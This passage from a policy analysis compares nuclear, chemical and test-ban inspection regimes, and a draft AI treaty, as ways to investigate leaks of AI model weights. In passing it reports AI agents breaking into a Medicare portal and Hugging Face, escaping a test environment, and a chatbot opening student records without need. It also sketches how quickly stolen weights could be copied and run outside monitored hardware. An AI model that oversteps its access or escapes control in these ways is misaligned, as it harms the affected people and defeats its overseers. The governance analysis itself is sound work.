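The IAEA itself asks to inspect. Other governments can pass it information, but they can't start an inspection with a formal request, as they can at the OPCW.

The IAEA's older power is the special inspection, an extra visit outside the routine programme. The rules are in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for its agreements with countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Such a country must send a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident suggests that it may have lost more than an agreed amount of nuclear material, or if a change in the containment has made unauthorized removal possible. The agency may then carry out a special inspection to check the report. It may also carry one out when it considers the country's information inadequate for its work.

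Of the rules in these treaties, the duty to report a loss best fits an AI leak. The country reports a possible loss and inspectors come to check the report, so nobody has to accuse the government. A similar rule for AI would cover a theft in which the host government was a victim, but it would work only if that government discovered the loss and admitted it.

The agency's actual right of entry is weaker. The agency and the country must consult at once, and the agency may then visit additional places "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the country may take the question to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member governments, and join the discussion. An unresolved dispute can go to three arbitrators, whose appointment could take two months. Each side has 30 days to name one, and those two have another 30 days to elect the third. If either deadline is missed, either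 side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointment.

In urgent cases, the Board can call on the country to act without delay, whether or not arbitration has begun. If the agency still can't verify that nuclear material is where it should be, the Board may report the country to the Security Council. North Korea defied such a call from the Board in 1993. The document doesn't specify how many hours may pass between the agency's first request and its inspectors' arrival.

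After Iraq turned out to have hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the agency, the Board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Countries join it voluntarily, but it binds them once it is in force. It was in force in 141 countries by March 2023, according to the IAEA (2023). It gives the agency "complementary access" to many places that routine inspections do not cover. The agency must normally give 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what its inspectors will do. Inspectors already at a nuclear site for other work can ask to see any other place on that site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

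The model text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), limits inspectors' access according to the type of place. On a declared nuclear site, the government must let them into any building. It must also give access to a research centre that works on nuclear technology but holds no nuclear material, but if it is "unable" to, it may try to satisfy the agency by other means. If the agency picks a place that the government never declared, inspectors may at first only collect environmental samples, such as dust, and may look around only if the samples don't settle the question. Before asking for access to settle a discrepancy, the agency must give the government a chance to explain it, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

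The agency can inspect at short notice largely because governments have already told it what they have and where. An AI inspectorate would need a similar register of laboratories and data centres. But it would have no equivalent of the dust sample, because copying a file leaves no residue.

The protocol also lets a government invite the agency to places the rules don't cover, and the agency must try to respond without delay. This would be useful after an accident, when a government may want outsiders to confirm its account.

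An AI agreement on the nuclear model would bind the United States and China less than most other countries. The five recognised nuclear powers have separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency that let them choose which civilian facilities to open to inspection. If the leading AI powers won similar terms, inspectors would have the weakest rights in the countries where a serious leak is most likely.

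### A treaty with rules but no inspections

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has never come into force. All 44 countries named in the treaty for this purpose must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Inspectors have practised its inspection procedures in exercises but have never carried out a real one.

Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), any member could request an inspection, but only based on readings from the treaty's own network of monitoring stations or technical information from "national technical means", a state's own satellites and other remote ways of watching another state. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* says that some negotiating countries wanted to exclude such information because the states with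 the most advanced equipment could use it selectively. The final wording allows such information if the state obtained it in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", which leaves room to object to evidence from spying.

This dispute would be much harder to settle for AI, because no monitoring stations can detect the theft of a model. A whistleblower's documents alone would not satisfy the test ban rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only "all appropriate information", which suits a leak better but also allows weaker evidence.

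Under the test ban treaty, the Director-General would have six hours after the Executive Council received a request to pass it to the accused state, and would ask that state for an explanation within 72 hours. The Council would have to decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, so it would have at most a day to consider a last-minute explanation. At least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour. If the Council approved the inspection, the team would have to arrive within six days of the request, after at least 24 hours' notice.

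The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives the inspected state 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the area, and they must start work within 72 hours of arriving in the country. They would begin at most nine days after the request. The inspection could then last 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more, because the inspectors might have to search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an underground explosion.

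### The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism

Countries can also organise an investigation without a new treaty. In 1987, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate any member state's report of chemical or biological weapons use that may have violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol or other international law. This arrangement, called the Secretary-General's Mechanism, has no permanent inspectors. Governments nominate experts and laboratories for a list kept by the UN, which trains some of the experts. By 2022 the list included about 500 experts and 80 laboratories.

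The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack without a Security Council vote. But the General Assembly, which set up this mechanism, can't order a country to admit inspectors, so the team still needs the host's consent. Secretaries-General have used the mechanism three times, in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013. Syria's government had requested an investigation, but the team didn't reach Damascus until five months later.

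This would be the easiest of the existing arrangements to copy for AI, because no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. If the UN already had a list of people who could examine a laboratory's servers, it could respond to an invitation much sooner than if it had to find them after a leak. But the list would not help if the host government refused access.

### The procedures compared

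The table sets out what each procedure requires. The row on the test ban treaty describes rules that are not yet in force.

| Procedure | Who may ask | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time to entry | What the state may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member state | A stated concern about a breach, with the information behind it | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it | At least 12 hours' notice, then access within 108 hours of arrival | A full view of sensitive items unrelated to chemical weapons, if it makes every reasonable effort to address the concern in other ways |
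| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | A report of lost material, or inadequate information from the state | The agency and the state by agreement, or the Board in urgent cases | No fixed limit | Access to additional places, until the Board or arbitrators settle the dispute |
| IAEA complementary access | The IAEA | None for a nuclear site, but a question or discrepancy for most other places | The IAEA | 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours on a site where inspectors are already working | Entry to some places away from nuclear sites, if it is unable to give it and tries to satisfy the agency in other ways |
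| Test ban inspection | Any member state | Monitoring data or technical information from a state's own sources | At least 30 of 51 Council members must vote in favour | Arrival within 6 days of the request, work within 72 hours of arrival | Access to sensitive places and information unrelated to the inspection |
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | Any UN member | A report that someone may have used chemical or biological weapons | The Secretary-General, with the host's consent | Whenever the host agrees | Entry |

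### Votes to stop and votes to start

Blocking an inspection in the OPCW's Council, which handles chemical weapons, takes 31 votes against it, while approving one in the test ban council takes 30 votes in favour. An abstention therefore helps the inspection go ahead in the OPCW's Council but helps the accused state in the test ban council.

Suppose a third of each council's members favoured an inspection, a third opposed it and a third would not take sides. At the OPCW, about 14 of the 41 members would vote to stop the inspection, far fewer than the 31 needed, so it would go ahead. On the test ban council, 17 of the 51 members would vote for the inspection, 13 fewer than needed, and the treaty says that all preparations must then stop.

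In a real dispute, many governments would probably abstain, because they buy AI services from the United States or China, or depend on one of them for security, and would rather not vote on an inspection of either. At the OPCW, a delegate who abstains in effect lets the inspection proceed, and so does one who can't get instructions from home within 12 hours. This is a strong reason to require votes to stop an inspection after an AI leak, because the logs may be lost during a long debate.

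A rule that makes inspections easy to start is also easier to abuse. A government could request an inspection mainly to see inside a rival's laboratory. The temptation would be greater in AI than in the chemical industry, because an idea glimpsed on a whiteboard can be worth a lot of money. Both treaties try to deter this with a review after the inspection. The OPCW's Council can consider making a government that has abused its right pay some of the costs. The test ban treaty goes further. According to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation set up to carry it out, its council could suspend a government's right to request inspections or to serve on the council. These penalties don't recover a trade secret, so protecting secrets would still depend mainly on the rules about what inspectors may see.

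The leading AI powers would probably want a rule that an inspection can start only if enough members vote for it. Late in the test ban talks, negotiators raised the votes needed to approve an inspection from a simple majority to 30 to meet China's objections. In April 1997, though, the United States and China both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless its Council stops it. The next year, Congress weakened the American commitment by allowing the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

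A treaty can also use different voting rules at different stages. Under the test ban treaty, an inspection would need 30 votes to begin. The team would send a progress report within 25 days, and the work would then continue unless 26 members voted within 72 hours to end it. Drilling and extra time would need 26 votes in favour. For an AI leak, a treaty could let inspectors secure the logs at once unless the council objected, but require a vote before they examined the model.

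Governments that join the Additional Protocol agree in advance to complementary access by the IAEA. The agency's staff decide each visit without a vote, which makes this the fastest arrangement.

### Names, visas and immunities

An approved inspection can still fail if the inspectors can't get into the country. A government usually has some say over who the inspectors are, and it can use this to delay the inspection.

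The Chemical Weapons Convention settles most of this in advance. Under the rules in *Part II General Rules of Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the OPCW sends each member a list of proposed inspectors, and anyone the member doesn't reject in writing within 30 days counts as accepted. A member can object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has given notice of an inspection, the inspected state can't remove anyone from that team. Members must also issue multiple-entry visas in advance, valid for at least two years. The members evidently thought this important, because they adopted a decision on visa procedures on 16 May 1997, less than three weeks after the convention took effect (reprinted in the OPCW's *General Rules of Verification*, 2015).

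Under the IAEA's older agreements, the agency must get a country's consent to each inspector, and the country can withdraw it at any time. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can only refer the matter to the Board. The country must grant visas "as quickly as possible", with no fixed deadline. The Additional Protocol tightened both rules. An inspector now counts as accepted if the country doesn't object within three months, and the country must issue visas within one month, valid for at least a year. The test ban treaty would require visas within 48 hours, or on arrival.

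Iran used the looser rules in September 2023, when it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Director General Rafael Grossi said Iran had removed about a third of the core group working there. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed it. Inspections continued with less expertise, and Iran could say it had not refused inspection.

This tactic could do more damage in AI. Few people know enough to examine an advanced model, and many of them have worked for a company that an inspectorate might visit. A host could reject them one by one as commercial rivals. The chemical weapons rules also keep nationals of the requesting and inspected states off a challenge inspection team. If China requested an inspection in California, that rule would exclude American and Chinese specialists, who make up a large share of the field.

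The requesting state may also propose an observer to go with the team. Under both treaties the inspected state should normally accept the observer but may refuse, in which case the inspectors must record the refusal in their report. An American laboratory would probably object strongly to a Chinese observer, and the rules would let its government refuse the observer while still admitting the inspectors.

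The chemical rules also address delays at the border. Each member gives the OPCW a standing clearance number for chartered aircraft and must approve the flight plan at least three hours before the team's departure. Officials may check the inspectors' equipment and exclude anything that isn't on the approved list, but the checks don't extend the deadlines for reaching the site. In an AI inspection, the equipment would include computers and storage drives, and an argument over their software could easily take up the first day.

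Once inside the country, OPCW inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats. The police may not arrest them, and officials may not search their rooms or open their papers and samples. Inspectors must still obey local law and must not interfere in the country's internal affairs. The Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity from legal proceedings if keeping it would obstruct justice. Without this protection, a government could threaten inspectors with prosecution for spying or tamper with what they had collected.

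Protecting samples is risky in an AI inspection, because a drive that officials may not open could contain a complete copy of the model's weights, and the inspection could then cause a second leak. The test ban protocol partly solves this by letting the inspected state examine samples and measurements and keep photographs of sensitive places unrelated to the inspection. A host government would probably insist on at least these rights, or require inspectors to analyse the data on the laboratory's own machines.

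If a government invites a team after an AI leak without a treaty in place, it will not yet have accepted a list of inspectors, issued visas or granted immunities. The two sides would have to negotiate each of these while the evidence aged, and the host could delay the visit for weeks without withdrawing the invitation.

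## How a proposed AI agency would ask, with a worked example

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would let inspectors into a suspected AI facility within 24 hours of a decision to send them, even in the United States or China. MIRI wants the world to stop working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Its treaty would cap the computing power for training any model, and the inspections are mainly meant to catch governments that train larger models in secret. The draft deals less well with a leak from a publicly known laboratory.

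One version of the draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It asks readers to treat many of the numbers "only as guesses". It also notes that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA, and that an AI treaty might do the same.

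### Eight votes and a day's notice

The website version, from If Anyone Builds It, would create the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). Article III gives the agency an Executive Council of 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by member states for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and a majority can approve an inspection. The United States or China could therefore lose a vote about one of its own laboratories, which cannot happen in the Security Council.

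Article X in *If Anyone Builds It* requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" for an inspection. A member state can present the information and ask for an inspection, or the agency's own analysts can bring it to the council. The council may then ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter.

The analysts would depend heavily on governments' intelligence services and on whistleblowers. Members would have to prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers, treat confidentiality agreements as void when they would prevent a report, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An engineer in California who told the agency or another member's government about a concealed data centre would have this protection, which the state's SB 53 doesn't offer.

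The voting rule is ambiguous and needs more work. Article X requires approval by "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight of the 15 members. But the general rule in Article III counts only members "present and voting", and only ten have to attend. If six members voted for an inspection, four voted against and five abstained, the request would fail under Article X but succeed under the general rule. Many governments would be tempted to abstain in a dispute involving the United States or China, so the outcome of a real request could depend on which rule applies.

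The 24-hour limit starts when the agency calls for the inspection, not when a government requests one. Before that, the council may spend 24 hours looking for consensus, and neither article sets a deadline for taking up the request. Entry within two days of the request would therefore be a good result.

While the host prepares, officials from the agency or any member state may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave it. This is stricter than the chemical weapons rules, which don't allow searches of people. It resembles a Cold War arrangement that Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, to enforce the 1987 treaty banning the two countries' intermediate-range missiles. The missiles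 they were looking for were about 16 metres long, whereas a model can leave through a network cable, and Article X doesn't require the operator to disconnect the site or preserve its logs.

The host's own police would count as officials of a member state, and they are probably the only such officials who could reach the gate within an hour. Relying on them is good enough if the host is the victim of a theft, but not if the host is hiding something.

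The agency could carry out up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changed the limit by majority vote. The 1987 missile treaty also allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year for its first three years. Twenty is more than enough for leaks alone, given that no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons convention.

### Whether a leak would count

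The agency could act only on "dangerous AI activities". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a second version of MIRI's draft, defines these as activities that substantially increase the risk that somebody will create a superintelligence. The articles on training, chips and research give the details, and the technical staff can propose changes later.

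Under the article on training, nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ operations. People could keep using existing models, but the coalition would monitor the chips running them if there were many chips.

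Suppose thieves copy one of these permitted models. The laboratory has not trained an illegal model, and its government has not allowed anyone else to train one. On a plain reading, the leak is not a dangerous AI activity, so the agency would have no grounds to inspect the laboratory.

A requesting state could reply that the thieves might retrain the stolen model beyond the 10²³ limit. That would break the rules, but inspectors would have to go wherever the thieves kept their copy instead of the laboratory. The state would have a better argument if an insider had also leaked the laboratory's training code, because the draft forbids sharing banned research, which could include methods that make training much more efficient. Leaking the code might therefore trigger an inspection when leaking only the weights would not, which is odd because a criminal could use the weights at once.

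A runaway model would fit the definition more easily, especially if it were doing AI research on its own. But the draft barely covers what finished models do. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They accepted that more dangerous models would require controls on use as well as training, and that such controls would be more invasive. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A limit on new training would not have stopped them, though they weren't building a superintelligence.

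The drafters could fix this with a short amendment that lists the loss of a capable model's weights as a reason to inspect and requires governments to report such losses, as the IAEA's agreements do for missing nuclear material. Deciding which models to include would be difficult, because some developers publish their weights on purpose. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has released an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to a headline beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons partly because people can easily download, copy and modify many advanced models. The objection doesn't rule out inspections, but there would be little point in investigating the theft of a model weaker than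 one that anybody can download.

### Who approves the team

Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved people so that this doesn't cause delay. But Article X doesn't specify how long a government has to approve a name, what its silence means, or whether it may withdraw its approval after the agency has announced an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention settles all three questions, and an AI treaty could copy its rules.

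The inspected state's right to approve inspectors probably doesn't give it a legal veto over the inspection. Its duty to grant access within 24 hours has no exceptions, and article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to carry out their treaties in good faith, so a government that rejected every candidate would be breaching its obligations. In practice, though, a stubborn government could come close to a veto by approving a respectable list of diplomats and engineers, none of whom could reconstruct a break-in from server logs, and then insisting on that list. If the agency's own analysts had raised the case, there would be no requesting state, and the inspected state would be the only government with a say over who the inspectors were.

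The agency would have trouble finding replacements. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and most of them would have to take a large pay cut to join. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Time would also be short, since a team based in The Hague would spend about 11 of its 24 hours flying to San Francisco.

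### The version led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues replace the ISIA with a coalition under an Executive Council. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, though it may add others later. It can approve an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection anywhere, including on its own territory. The other conditions for inspections are almost the same as on the website. Credible information triggers an inspection, inspectors get access within 24 hours, and there can be at most 20 inspections a year.

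The difference would matter a great deal to a country like Australia. Suppose it belonged to the treaty and wanted inspectors to examine OpenAI's records of the agent that got into its Medicare portal. Under the website version, it would need eight votes, which would not have to include the American one. The paper's version would require the consent of both the United States and China, which would be harder to get than an invitation from the United States alone.

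Australia might get more from the paper's dispute procedure. One government can send another a formal question about its compliance, with copies to the council and the director-general. The other must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long.

They defend the two-member council by arguing that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and that major powers will join only if it suits their interests. They are probably right. The website version would be far more useful to other countries, but it is hard to imagine either government signing a treaty that let eight others send inspectors to its best laboratory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their own version yet. They suggest working towards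 it in stages, starting with joint declarations and research on verification. Secure lines of communication and yearly confidential reports on data centres would follow, and the two countries would test their verification methods before agreeing to binding limits.

The paper's rules on routine monitoring could do more about a leak than its challenge inspections. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Every large cluster of chips would be under continuous verification, which might include cameras, resident inspectors and measurements of network traffic. These monitors might notice a terabyte of data leaving the building, and some would already be inside when a leak was reported. But their task would be to check how the chips were used, so the treaty would also have to let them investigate a theft. The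 inspectors who approve training runs may not take data or storage devices away, a sensible precaution against a second leak.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* doubts that any plan of this type can succeed. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which many scholars and policymakers favoured for nuclear technology in its early years. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. It would also have to investigate its own leaks, and outsiders judging the result would have no rival laboratory to consult.

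### Alarms instead of accusations

In all these procedures except the IAEA's, an inspection depends on governments being willing to make or support an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this is a serious weakness, because states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. Their proposal came out of a two-day event in April 2026, where about 60 people worked with treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden.

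The proposed inspectorate would rely on a global monitoring network that collects data on electricity use, computer chip exports and cloud service use, and any measurements companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Certain anomalies in the use of computing power would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

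This would suit a search for secret training, which uses a great deal of electricity over weeks or months. It would help much less with a stolen model, because copying a file uses hardly any power. An escaped model might show up if it ran on thousands of normally idle chips, but 1,200 agents on a large developer's servers could easily be mistaken for ordinary customers.

A treaty could make inspection automatic whenever a regulator received a developer's own report of a leak, such as the one the European code of practice requires. This would give companies another reason not to report leaks, so the penalty for hiding one would have to be much worse than a week-long inspection.

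Automatic triggers don't remove politics either, because somebody has to set them. A government that feared inspection would argue for a high threshold years in advance, when fewer people were paying attention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration for later work. Under the treaty described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, members would instead pause AI development when AI safety institutes judged that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. Such institutes could also judge whether a leak was serious enough for an inspection, though a government that funds its institute may be able to influence the judgment.

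The Uppsala data support the case for an independent inspectorate to a limited extent. The database covers 99 ways of verifying compliance in treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other in 95% of cases under treaties between two countries, while an international body did the inspecting in 47.4% of cases under treaties with more members. Using the same data, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that international bodies handled 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they accounted for only 21% of all the arrangements.

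Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties in the database, while Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements. Neither team explains the difference, but it doesn't affect the percentages, which both teams calculate from the same 99 arrangements. A bigger limitation is the small sample of 13 cases. The figures also reflect what negotiators agreed to, which is not always what inspectors later did. Negotiators evidently prefer an international body when the inspection is likely to be hostile, but the data can't show that such a body gains access more often.

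Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments focus for now on overseeing the laboratories in their own countries, and prepare an international inspectorate for the longer term. This is more realistic than waiting for a treaty, and other proposals also begin with domestic oversight.

### Leaving companies to their own governments

Under a scheme called jurisdictional certification, an international organisation would check whether each country's regulation of AI met agreed standards. National regulators would deal with the companies, and foreign inspectors would not enter them. Member countries could refuse to import AI products from countries that did not meet the standards.

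Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, not the airlines themselves. In January 2014 the American aviation regulator judged that India's supervision did not meet the organization's standards. It barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States until April 2015, by which time India had improved its supervision.

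After an AI leak, the certifying organisation would ask the national regulator to investigate, then judge whether it had done so properly. A government could accept this much more easily than a foreign team inspecting a private laboratory. The arrangement would work well if the government was as angry about the leak as everyone else, but badly if it wanted to protect a favoured company, because the only sanction would be a loss of certification months later. Few countries could realistically stop buying AI from the United States, whatever the certifier concluded.

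Belfield also wants an international agency to monitor national regulation and make it consistent across countries. He would support the agency with an agreement to control the spread of advanced chips, which would give it some leverage over countries that have to import them but much less over a country that makes its own.

The agency could begin with trial inspections. While negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, several governments held practice inspections at their own plants to find out what inspectors needed to see and which secrets were at risk. An AI company could do the same with an invented leak. Its engineers would copy a harmless file out of the building, and a visiting team would try to work out from the logs when it left and where it went. If the team failed even with a willing host, the agency would learn this before a real emergency.

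Independent audits could improve the records that a later inspection would rely on. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, calls for countries to register the most capable models before release, set a fixed legal deadline for incident reports and require audits that cover test environments as well as released products. August, an AI auditor, describes a university whose chatbot had begun to open students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, because no rule required one. Covering test environments makes sense because OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026, and an audit limited to released products could have missed the problem.

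Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, similarly propose limiting the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. National audits don't give a foreign government a right to see the results, but they do produce results it can ask for.

China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization doesn't appear to have any inspection role. Its founding agreement aims for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. It is unlikely to investigate the theft of a model, because it encourages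 developers to publish their models.

### A terabyte in thirteen minutes

Suppose someone copies a one-terabyte model, with one trillion weights, from a data centre in California. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the copy takes 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes.

The table shows how many complete copies the same connection could send before inspectors entered the building. The figure for the Chemical Weapons Convention is based on the longest wait the convention allows at an undeclared site, which is 12 hours of notice plus 108 hours after the team lands.

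| Procedure | Time before entry | Copies sent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| ISIA draft, counting from the agency's call | 24 hours | 108 |
| ISIA draft, with a full day of talks in the council first | 48 hours | 216 |
| Chemical challenge inspection | 120 hours | 540 |

The real number could be far higher, because people who receive copies can pass them on. If everyone with a copy sent it to one new person about every 13 minutes, a single copy would become 1,024 after ten rounds, or about two hours and ten minutes.

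The delay before anyone asks for an inspection is likely to be longer still. OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice its agent in the Medicare portal. In the California example, the thief would almost certainly have finished before any official heard about the theft, so a shorter deadline for inspectors would not help.

Inspectors could interrupt the copying only if the laboratory had already slowed its outgoing traffic. The transfer would take 24 hours at about 93 megabits per second and 120 hours at about 19. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had started to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A thief could halve the transfer time by compressing the model to half a byte per weight, but a rate limit would still gain more time than any treaty deadline could.

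Speed matters more for preserving evidence. A company may delete detailed network records after a few weeks, and a guilty employee may delete them sooner. But the host government can order the company by telephone to keep its logs, long before a foreign team could arrive. If the logs are intact, inspectors could still establish when the file left, how much of it was taken and whether the company's account was true.

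The inspectors could also help to find copies of the file. The logs may show the address it was sent to, and the laboratory can supply a hash that identifies exact copies. An inspectorate could pass both to other governments, whose officials could search data centres in their countries. The inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a copy at a large commercial provider, but small installations would be much harder to search.

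Even a treaty designed to track the world's AI chips could miss a working copy of the stolen model in a rented office. The paper version of MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, they have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which is enough to hold the one-terabyte model with some room to run it. The thief could also retrain the model, and at full speed the 16 chips would take about 73 days to reach the limit of 10²³ operations for further training.

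Inspectors would have a better chance of preventing a second theft. Whoever took the model may still have a password or a hidden way into the network, and other laboratories may use the same faulty software. A previously unknown flaw, like the one OpenAI's models used in July, stays open everywhere until someone reports it to the software's maker. An inspection could help even weeks after the copying ended, because the laboratory might well have a newer model on the same servers by then.

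## Why governments refuse inspection, and what follows

Even a late inspection needs the government's consent, and governments have kept inspectors out in some of the most serious cases on record. Two of these, at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union and Wuhan in China, involved a suspected laboratory leak. In North Korea, Syria and Iran, inspectors suspected a breach of a nuclear treaty. Each government gave reasons for refusing, some better than others.

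### Sverdlovsk: an outbreak blamed on meat

In October 1979, six months after the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report of a germ accident in Russia. American analysts then reviewed satellite images from that spring. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound in the city. On 17 March 1980 the American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow.

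The Soviet foreign ministry answered three days later, and the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) contains a translation. The ministry confirmed an outbreak but blamed meat sold without veterinary checks. It argued that a natural outbreak had nothing to do with the Biological Weapons Convention, so the Americans had no basis for their question. It also accused them of inventing a pretext to discredit the convention while its members were reviewing it in Geneva.

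Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and Moscow didn't let investigators in. Instead, it sent scientists to the United States in April 1988 to present autopsy data at meetings arranged by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the case for the CIA. Meselson thought the tainted-meat story plausible, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

He changed his mind once his team could visit Sverdlovsk, in June 1992 and August 1993, after Boris Yeltsin had come to power and blamed the military. The KGB had reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, but autopsy slides survived and showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team also mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most had lived or worked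 in a narrow zone running south from the military laboratory, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak.

The visits established where the anthrax came from, but not what the laboratory had been doing with it. Meselson estimated that at most a gram had escaped, which could fit the defensive research the convention allows. American intelligence analysts thought pounds had escaped, which would point to a weapons plant. In 1998 a Russian general still denied that the military was responsible.

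No treaty covers AI leaks, so a government asked about a runaway AI model would not even have to deny the accident the way Moscow did. It could also offer selected logs to friendly experts abroad. Selected evidence can mislead even a capable scientist who knows the subject well, as it misled Meselson.

### Wuhan: a plan that presumed guilt

The mission that went to Wuhan in early 2021 was a joint study by international and Chinese experts. Its report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". In July, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said there had been a "premature push" to rule one out. He proposed a second phase in five parts, including an audit of laboratories in the area where the first cases had appeared.

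China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase of research into the origins of COVID-19 on 22 July 2021. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of health, said it was "impossible" to accept (Moritsugu, 2021, *China won't accept WHO's second phase plan to study COVID-19 origins*). He objected that one of its research priorities was whether China had broken laboratory rules. Other officials said the first phase had already reached a clear conclusion and the search should move on to early cases in other countries. China had earlier withheld raw data on patients, citing privacy law.

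Chinese officials also suggested that the United States invite an international team to Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland (Fletcher and Hoecklin, 2021, *China Rejects WHO Plan for Next Phase of COVID Origins Investigation*). There was no good evidence that the virus had come from there, but the suggestion was awkward because Washington was asking China to open its laboratories and had not offered to open its own. The White House called China's position irresponsible and dangerous. American intelligence agencies finished a 90-day review in August 2021 but disagreed about where the virus had come from.

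WHO's 27-member advisory group on the origin of SARS-CoV-2 reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence pointed to animals. However, WHO (2025) said that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, said that the laboratory hypothesis "could not be investigated or excluded". She said the group had also asked the United States and Germany for unpublished intelligence but had not received it (Fletcher and Anderson, 2025, *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2*).

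If the virus did come from animals, the refusal has probably harmed China, because its own records might have ended the accusation years ago. If the records show something else, the refusal has kept that hidden. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and after an AI leak an innocent laboratory could remain under the same suspicion for years.

### North Korea: military sites

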